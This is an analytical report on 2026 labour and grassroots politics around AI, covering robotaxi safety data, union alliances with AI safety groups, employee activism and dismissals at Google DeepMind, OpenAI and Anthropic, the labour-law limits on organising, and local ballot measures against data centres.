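The most detailed evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers its cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with federal regulators. The study compares these with crashes involving human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. It adjusts the human data for minor injury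 crashes never reported to the police.

Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less common (plausible range 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. By June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. The company's own figures up to that date showed about 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 91% fewer with a serious injury or death.

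Waymo employees wrote the crash study, and Waymo supplied the mileage. But a mileage error of a few per cent could not produce an 80% difference, and the company can't easily hide serious crashes on city streets. Insurance records also agree with the crash data. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, when human drivers would have produced about 26. The insurer Swiss Re took part in that work, but Waymo did too, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

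The evidence is much weaker for deaths. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would be expected to cause or suffer about one death over 96 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as that driver would have about a 30% chance of recording none. Researchers need several hundred million miles before they can say much about deaths.

The figures also cover only Waymo's cars, mostly on city streets in mild weather. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival, ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Waymo recalled its own software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

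### Would blocking them cause more injuries?

If these results hold, a law that keeps robotaxis off city streets probably causes more injuries than it prevents. How many more depends on what the robotaxis replace. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.8, which is 80% fewer. If a share *s* of the robotaxis' miles replaces miles that people would have driven, the change is:

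**Injury crashes per million robotaxi miles = 0.8 − 4s**

With s = 0.7, there are two fewer injury crashes for every million miles that robotaxis drive. If s falls below 0.2, because most passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, injuries rise even though each robotaxi is safer than a human driver. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula ignores injuries on the non-car trips that robotaxis replace. A share that low seems unlikely for a taxi service, but cheap robotaxis that drew passengers from buses would lower s.

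Requiring a human operator may not provide the benefits of both, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The same worry about boredom came up in the dispute over a third crew member in airline cockpits. An operator can still help after a breakdown or a crash, and during early tests, when the software fails more often.

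The unions' best reply is that results for cars don't apply to heavy lorries. A loaded lorry can weigh 80,000 pounds, takes longer to stop than a car and does most of its driving at motorway speeds. Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, began running them between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 and had passed 100,000 driverless miles by that autumn. One long-haul driver can cover that distance in about a year, so it was far too short to compare serious crash rates with those of human drivers. For lorries, and for cars in snow, it is reasonable to require an operator until the company has shown good results. The Massachusetts bill went further by making no exception for fleets with a good record.

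The second reply is that driverless vehicles would put drivers out of work. The United States has more than two million drivers of heavy lorries, and many would struggle to find other work at similar pay. Job loss is a deployment harm, so it counts against driverless vehicles even if they prevent injuries. But permanently requiring a human operator would harm other road users by leaving them exposed to avoidable crashes. Legislators could instead tax driverless miles and spend the money on severance pay, pensions and retraining. Unions have reason to doubt such promises, since a legislature can cut a retraining fund once the jobs have gone, while drivers who are still employed keep some bargaining power.

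### The alliance with AI safety groups

Unions and AI safety groups have found it easiest to cooperate on preemption. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reprints a letter on federal AI legislation that about 40 organisations sent to Congress in the spring of 2026. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the service workers' union SEIU, the Communications Workers of America and the Writers Guild of America West, as well as two groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute added its name on 7 May, after the letter was sent.

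The letter asked for federal rules that protect workers and for a law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not ask Congress to test frontier models or prevent loss of control. The safety groups therefore supported a mainly union agenda in return for help protecting state laws. Unions wanted to keep laws such as SB 947, and safety groups wanted to keep SB 53. In November the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act accepted a federal floor. The letter may have contributed, but the midterm results are a simpler explanation for the timing.

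The two sides also use the same words for different dangers. The AFL-CIO's press release on the February event in Sacramento, *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, warns of "existential risks that AI poses to workers" and calls for "AI safety laws". The risks it refers to are lost jobs, surveillance and weaker rights. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, uses "existential risk" to mean human extinction or permanent loss of control.

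The aims of unions and AI safety groups differ when a system is safe but replaces workers. A driverless lorry with an excellent crash record would satisfy most people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, since it can't design a virus or escape its developer's control. The Teamsters would still oppose it. Conversely, a union could accept a very powerful model if the employer promised retraining and a share of the profits, while a safety group might want nobody to build it. Construction unions have another reason to disagree with groups that want to slow AI, because their members build the data centres.

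These differences allow a legislator to satisfy one partner at the other's expense. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have done this by overriding SB 53 while probably leaving SB 947 in force. A bill could also do the reverse, keeping the rules for frontier developers and overriding those for employers. The alliance protects both kinds of law only if each partner refuses deals that would protect only its own kind.

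## Employees of AI companies: petitions, resignations and the DeepMind union drive

Most unions that lobby over AI represent people who might lose work to it. The researchers who build frontier models seldom belong to a union, but their employers would struggle to replace them, which gives them leverage that clerks and drivers lack. They have used it mainly to press their employers about military contracts and the speed of AI development.

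### Project Maven and the pledge that followed

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations. Several resigned, and Google eventually gave up the contract, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. After the protest, Google also publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google had chosen to take the work, so the protest probably made a large difference to its decision to give up the contract.

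It probably did much less to reduce military misuse of AI. Maven continued without Google, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, and employees had no contract that obliged the company to keep it.

Later protests at Google achieved less. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people, saying they had disrupted its offices. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, a protest group puts the total at about 50, and some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the occupied offices.

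In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees urged the company not to let the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", but Google signed the deal anyway. Current and former staff told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. Refusing had also become riskier for AI companies. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others agreed to similar deals, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

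### The union drive at DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, began organising after Google dropped the pledge. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. Only union members voted, and people who have joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of what the others in a group of at least 1,000 staff think.

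The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries and to restore the 2018 pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds. None of these demands would raise their pay, so the campaign shows that some AI staff will organise on behalf of people outside the company.

On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It offered talks through Acas, a public mediation service. The talks did not lead to an agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. In Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger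 Union Ballot* (2026), John Chadfield of the CWU accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind maintained that it had "acted in good faith from the outset". On 1 December Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that staff expected to vote soon and that the union would bargain for 1,200 people.

### What the unions would gain by winning

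On 6 April 2026, a change in British law made such ballots easier for unions to win. A union no longer has to show in advance that most staff are likely to support it, and it needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Under the old rules, at least 40% of the group also had to vote in favour. In a group of 1,200, that meant 480 votes. Now, if 400 people vote, 201 votes in favour are enough. To apply, a union still needs a minimum share of the staff as members. Penningtons' *Trade union law changes from April 2026* gives this share as 10%, while Irwin Mitchell's *Trade unions* says a figure between 2% and 10% will replace it.

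Since the end of October, unions have also had the right to enter workplaces to recruit and organise, though not to organise strikes, as Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026) explains. If the employer and the union can't agree on terms, the CAC decides. Agreements last up to two years, and the model terms include weekly visits, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Google quickly made such an agreement with another union, Prospect, which can now try to recruit about 7,000 of Google's UK staff. The agreement does not cover DeepMind, UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports.

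A union can still lose a recognition vote under easier rules. In November 2026, 75.3% of votes cast by UK staff of the games company Rockstar were against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). DeepMind's staff are also divided over the campaign's main issue. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who helped organise the union drive and then resigned in October, said many colleagues accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China.

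Even if the union won recognition, Google would not have to negotiate over its military contracts. When the CAC orders recognition, the employer must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. DeepMind's management argues that bargaining covers those three subjects but not the choice of projects, and it is largely right about what the law can compel.

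The union could still threaten a strike, which in Britain doesn't require recognition but does require a postal ballot and a dispute that is mainly about employment. In 1977, for example, the Court of Appeal ruled that a broadcasting union did not have a trade dispute when it planned to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, as a protest against apartheid. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the union might have had one if it had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Later judges have doubted that rewording a political demand is enough to create a trade dispute.

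DeepMind's staff could therefore most plausibly strike over their demand for the right to refuse projects, because it concerns their own duties. A lawful strike would also be less risky than before, because since February 2026 British employers can't fairly dismiss anyone for taking part in one, however long it lasts. Some staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

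### A petition that executives signed

In the United States, AI staff organised mostly over the speed of development. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, 1,171 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatures later rose to 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs.

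The petition asked for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It made no demands of employers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Companies that fear falling behind if they slow down alone have good reason to want limits that bind everyone. The petition was therefore closer to joint lobbying by staff and management than to a labour protest.

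Some of the petition's signers had doubts about deliberate pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the petition mainly because it would show people how widely others shared the concern. This may have been its main effect on staff, since an employee who knows that a thousand others are worried risks less by speaking up.

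### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Employees at several companies then urged executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprinted article based on interviews with a dozen of them. Others spoke publicly without resigning, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%.

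That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help employees together "hold a company to its safety commitments" and encourages those who stay to consider how to use their leverage.

Executives also responded within days. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it.

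### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI published no details of what they had done.

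The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied leaking any intellectual property.

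Both accounts give contact with outsiders as part of the reason. OpenAI claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but outsiders can't assess this without evidence, which OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold. The researchers' accounts need checking too, because they have their reputations to protect. California's SB 53 might not have helped them, because it protects reports to managers and public authorities, and METR is neither.

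In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety groups. A research leader replied in a staff memo that OpenAI "strongly agreed", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It was easy for OpenAI to agree, and the dismissals may still discourage others. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

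### Which decisions staff changed

The table compares six decisions that followed staff protests. The gift in the table is one that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to make to the super PAC network Leading the Future.

| Decision | What staff did | Other possible causes | Evidence that staff mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Project Maven | Petition and resignations | Bad publicity | Strong |
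| Google signs the 2026 Pentagon deal | More than 600 objected | | Staff failed |
| DeepMind moves to amend lifelong bans on criticising the company | Liguori published her contract when she resigned | Press coverage of military AI | Fairly strong |
| Brockman drops a second $25 million gift | Many OpenAI employees objected | Poor publicity for AI super PACs | Moderate |
| Amodei calls for slower progress | Coxon resigned and others urged a pause | The Hugging Face hack; faster progress | Weak |
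| Anthropic delays its next model | Same | Fear of theft; unfinished alignment work | Weak |

Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), more than the views in it. The essay appeared four days after the resignation, which suggests that staff pressure mattered, but Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow down, and Amodei had signed the July petition. In the essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is how quickly AI had advanced since the summer.

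Amodei (2026) later announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, and that nobody outside the company can check the original date. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason. Employees may well have wanted that too, but neither the prospectus nor Amodei's announcement shows that they caused the delay.

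The delay also seems to have gained very little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. A small figure is plausible because rivals kept training and Anthropic could continue research on its existing models. The forecasters want a much longer pause and an international agreement, so they have some reason to stress how little one company achieves. But even if the true figure is five times their estimate, the delay gained only about two weeks.

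Staff may influence companies more through recruitment than through protest. In an essay quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. His account flatters Anthropic, and recruits may say what their new employer wants to hear. Still, it fits the idea that companies respond when scarce researchers can choose their employer.

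### The case for organising

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that safety-minded employees should organise. He thinks they don't need formal union recognition because they are hard to replace. If a dozen leading researchers threaten to leave, their company will want to negotiate even if the law doesn't require it. US law also protects employees who act together over working conditions, even if they have no union.

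He suggests that an organised group could demand fair procedures before dismissals, outside evaluators by a fixed date, and information about how much computing power goes to safety. The group could also help a company that already takes safety seriously, because executives struggle to make believable promises when nobody inside can enforce them. Their promises would be more credible if the group would protest when one was broken.

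Alexander's most ambitious idea is for staff at rival companies to coordinate. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a "looped transformer", a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because they fear that Anthropic will build one first. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would need to fear that the other would get there first. Companies worry that antitrust law forbids them to make such a deal, but Alexander argues that unions face less scrutiny.

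### What US law would protect

The legal protection is narrower than Alexander suggests. It excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. In 1980 it put Yeshiva University's professors in that category because they largely decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. A researcher who runs experiments is probably protected, but one who leads a team or chooses which models to build, and so has more leverage over the company, may not be.

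Whether the law protects a protest also depends on its aim. Alexander is right that many safety demands are also about working conditions. Staff could lawfully protest against unfair dismissals, understaffed safety teams or the automation of their own jobs. But he accepts that a danger to the whole world probably doesn't count as a working condition. A 2004 ruling by the NLRB, the US labour board, supports him. The board held that the law didn't protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents' welfare and not over their own conditions. An AI researcher who warns about the public's safety could also be unprotected.

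US labour law also gives staff who stop all work over working conditions more protection than those who refuse only some tasks. It generally lets an employer fire people who draw their pay while choosing which work to do. OpenAI could probably fire researchers who kept working but refused to build a looped transformer. Miners may refuse a dangerous task, but only if the danger is to miners.

Alexander understates strikers' rights when he writes that a company can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled. In a lawful strike over working conditions, the company may keep the replacements, but it must offer the strikers suitable vacancies as they arise.

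His antitrust argument is partly right. Federal law exempts a union from antitrust rules when it acts alone in its members' interests, but it can lose the exemption if it joins with businesses to limit competition. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had combined with manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. In 1965 the Court held that the miners' union would lose its exemption if it had agreed with large coal companies to impose wages on smaller ones.

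Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would have the strongest legal case if they acted without their managers and in response to a threat to their own jobs. An agreement that executives encouraged as a way round antitrust law would look much more like a deal between the companies. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal, but expects any penalty to be weak. But antitrust plaintiffs can win three times their losses, which could be a large sum if a court found that a strike had unlawfully delayed a major product.

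The law on secondary pressure also limits what unions can do to other companies. Anthropic's staff could strike over what Anthropic builds, even at the request of OpenAI's staff, but not to make Anthropic stop buying computing power from a firm that also supplies a reckless rival. Alexander thinks court cases might last longer than the time left before AI overtakes human researchers, but the NLRB must seek a quick injunction when it has reasonable cause to believe that a union has broken this rule. British law is stricter and would not let DeepMind's staff strike in support of workers at another company.

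To coordinate, employees would also have to tell a rival's staff something about their own company's plans. Labour law doesn't protect people who reveal trade secrets, and OpenAI justified its October dismissals by accusing the researchers of mishandling information.

Alexander replies that the law matters less than scarcity, because a company would hesitate to fire dozens of researchers it can't replace. OpenAI did fire three well-known safety researchers at once, despite the bad publicity. But it may see safety researchers as easier to lose than the people who make its models more capable, so the dismissals don't show that it would fire a larger and more varied group.

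### Would organised staff choose safety?

OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within days, and three board members who had focused on safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). The board had barely explained its decision, so staff could oppose it and still care about safety. Many also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

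The episode supports the argument from scarcity, but it shows that staff may use their power against the people trying to restrain a company. In 2026 several executives publicly supported the option to slow down, while about nine in ten staff, if Wang's guess is right, did not sign the petition, though some may never have seen it. A union that represented everyone might therefore be less cautious than the company's managers, while a smaller group of committed researchers would be more cautious but easier for the company to bypass.

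Owning shares gives staff a direct reason to oppose a slowdown. A researcher with $5 million of stock would lose $1 million if a long pause cut its price by 20%. But someone who still has $4 million can afford to lose a few months' pay in a strike. It's also unclear that every delay lowers the share price. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose about 7% on the day its six-week delay made headlines, although index funds were also buying them that day.

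A strike at one company also leaves its rivals free to continue. Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, but hopes that a deal between two groups of staff could become a model for governments. The campaign at DeepMind has the same problem, since Maven continued after Google left it. Organising several companies at once would help, and the DeepMind organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them.

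Employees may not have long to organise. Alexander warns that AI could start to make AI researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could call them replaceable. They applied to the CAC more than six months after requesting recognition, and the ballot was still to come. An informal group can act sooner than a recognised union, but it can't make the company bargain.

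### Quitting or staying

Resigning can attract more attention than years of internal objections. Coxon's resignation started a public debate and prompted members of Congress to call for investigations, in large part because it followed the Hugging Face hack and confirmed what many colleagues already thought. Many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 with less effect. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that those who wanted to publish research on AI risks faced a "chilling effect" within the company.

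Resignations also change who is left to vote. Suppose a union ballot would pass by 610 votes to 590. If 30 of the union's supporters resign in protest before the vote, it fails by 580 to 590. The people most likely to quit over safety are those a safety campaign most needs, and a company that loses them may also become less careful in its daily work. Losing a hard-to-replace researcher may slow the company for a while, but it may slow AI development overall much less if she joins a competitor.

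Liguori considered leaving DeepMind in 2024 or 2025, but stayed another year to help organise the union and a demonstration outside the company's office. When she resigned, she published a contract that banned researchers for life from criticising DeepMind, and the company moved to change it. She could tell the public more because she had stayed, although she thinks she and her colleagues should have gone on strike.

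Alexander also suggests that researchers threaten to resign unless the company makes a specific change. This could win a concession without the company losing the researchers. The threat works best if several people make it together and the company believes they would leave, but the company also learns whom to watch. Alexander notes that companies track who opens leaked documents, and that complaining internally before leaking makes an employee easier to identify. He advises anyone considering a leak to speak first to a lawyer at Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers, and to use a personal device.

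## Data centres: local opposition and construction unions

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computer chips. They can't use the chips until a building with a power supply is ready, so blocking construction is one possible way to slow AI. But most people who fought data centres in 2026 were residents who objected to the buildings themselves, and the unions whose members build data centres largely sided with the industry.

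### What voters decided on 3 November

The research group Ballotpedia counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters voted against adding a review step for industrial projects.

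The table shows how much the measures differed legally. The Ohio examples come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and the Kansas example comes from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

| Type of measure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a certain size | Sunbury, Ohio: nothing over 25 megawatts (MW) | 79% in favour |
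| Complete ban | Hubbard, Ohio | 76% in favour |
| Ban for a fixed period | Kansas: ten years for sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Passed |
| Public vote on each large project | Grove City, Ohio | 54.6% in favour |
| Reversal of a planning decision | Wilmington, Ohio: over 500 acres zoned for industry | At least 79% in favour |
| Condition on tax breaks | Perry, Ohio: developers must post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue | 87% in favour |
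| Advisory question, not binding | Monroeville, Ohio: whether to allow data centres | 87% against |

A cap of 25 MW allows a conventional data centre but excludes the large campuses that AI companies build, which can draw several hundred megawatts. But state law often protects developers who already have approval, and WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

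Local campaigners strongly influenced whether these rules existed. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents needed 212 valid signatures and handed in 229 after a last-minute search for names, an organiser recounts in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. A campaign group told Capital B that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Spending did not decide these votes, even if the true ratio was a tenth of that.

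Ohio residents complained most about electricity bills, and also about noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret. None of the reasons WVXU lists concerns what advanced AI might do. Residential electricity prices in Ohio had risen by more than 20% since 2024, although data centres were only one of several causes, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026).

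A local ban can move a data centre's noise elsewhere, but it may not relieve pressure on electricity bills. Ohio shares a power grid with all or part of 12 other states, so a data centre that moves to Pennsylvania still adds to demand on the same grid. Rules on who pays could do more about bills. From January 2027, Virginia will require large users to commit to 14-year contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security, or up to $150 million for a 100 MW site, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

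### What construction unions gain and lobby for

Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) represents electricians around Washington, D.C. Its members worked about 14 million hours a year a decade ago and 28 million in 2025, one of its officials writes in The Iola Register's *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too* (2026). Experienced members earn $62 an hour plus $30 in benefits. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reports that data centres provide at least half of the local's work.

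National unions have also negotiated labour agreements for whole projects. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that the construction unions' umbrella body signed one with OpenAI and Oracle in April 2026 for their Stargate campus in Michigan, and that about 700 union members were working there by the summer.

These unions lobbied to protect the work. They opposed an Illinois proposal that data centres supply their own energy and an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption for the industry. In May the IBEW urged members to lobby Congress against any ban on construction. In September the IBEW and four other unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and a Blackstone-owned data centre operator in the American Infrastructure Alliance. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, the alliance offered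 to help officials in seven states write standards, in the hope of avoiding moratoria.

Unions also worked against a Maine bill that would have stopped permits for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. It is unknown how much the unions influenced her, but the veto made little difference to computing power. *AI數據中心泡沫破裂* (莊, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the ban would have affected less than 5 MW of planned capacity.

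Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told AP that if his union backed a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". He probably understates his members' power. They work on more than 90% of US data centre projects, according to the union's own survey, and technology companies say they are short of skilled workers. A refusal to build could delay the projects, though it might not stop them, since non-union workers do much of the work.

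### The split in the AFL-CIO

The AFL-CIO includes both unions whose members build data centres and unions whose members fear that AI will replace them. Delegates debated this conflict at its 2026 convention in Minneapolis. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, said they agreed that data centres should pay their fair share, use water and electricity carefully, and provide union jobs. When an interviewer suggested that she would not support a moratorium, she replied, "No," according to Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*.

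Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that delegates also passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. The compromise let construction unions keep their projects while other unions campaigned for rules on AI at work. It was easier to reach because most of those rules govern how employers use AI and don't limit the amount of computing power that companies build.

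Not every part of the federation accepted it. In July the Huron Valley Area Labor Federation called for a moratorium on large data centres. It is the AFL-CIO's regional body for four Michigan counties, including the one with the Stargate campus. Its president, Ian Robinson, said most members "don't derive any benefits from construction, but they sure as hell pay the cost" (WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026)).

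National Nurses United is in a similar position, because nurses would lose no work if data centre construction stopped. Its president, Jamie Brown, told the convention that billionaires had "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us". That autumn the union went beyond the AFL-CIO's position and became a partner in a national walkout to "Freeze AI".

### What the walkout achieved

The walkout took place on 20 October in more than 50 US cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes AI researchers who fear human extinction, and also cites job losses, surveillance and climate damage as reasons to protest.

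Local organisers interpreted "freeze" differently. One Denver organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres, while students in nearby Golden talked about cheating, the climate and the job market for programmers (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). In Boston the demand was to halt AI development until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight, and the head of the state teachers' union called for "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026)).

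No government had adopted a freeze by early December. The closest federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, before the walkout. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

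The event also lacked a strike's main source of power, which is the loss it causes an employer. Local reports describe students and rallies, and AI companies lose nothing when students miss a class. It worked more like grassroots lobbying, which may take years to show results. The organisers' model is the 1982 nuclear freeze march that filled Central Park, five years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty to cut nuclear arsenals.

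### How much capacity the limits block

Estimates of the effect of local opposition differ enormously. One tracker, Data Center Watch, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports. But many announced projects would never have gone ahead. Developers often apply in several places and then choose one. Goldman (2026), in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, cites a real estate professor who expects companies to build only 180 of the 565 gigawatts (GW) they have planned. (A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, and New York City's demand peaks at about 10 GW.)

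SemiAnalysis tried to avoid this problem by comparing each moratorium with the records of individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) summarises the results, which predate the November votes. Most moratoria only stop new applications, so they don't affect projects that already have approval. Others expire before a project needs its permit or don't cover the site. SpaceX, for example, planned a data centre on land that Brownsville, Texas, had removed from its city limits. A Pennsylvania township, however, delayed a project because it adopted its pause before the developer applied.

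| Limits | Estimated effect | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria and New York's state pause, before November (Tom's Hardware) | 2.3 GW delayed | 38 GW expected to open in 2027 |
| Ohio's local bans (Rystad Energy) | About 1 GW blocked | 121 GW expected in 2027–30 |
| A new Texas pause, until September 2027 (Rystad Energy) | About 3 GW delayed | Same |
| State pauses that last a further year (Rystad Energy) | Over 10 GW delayed | Same |

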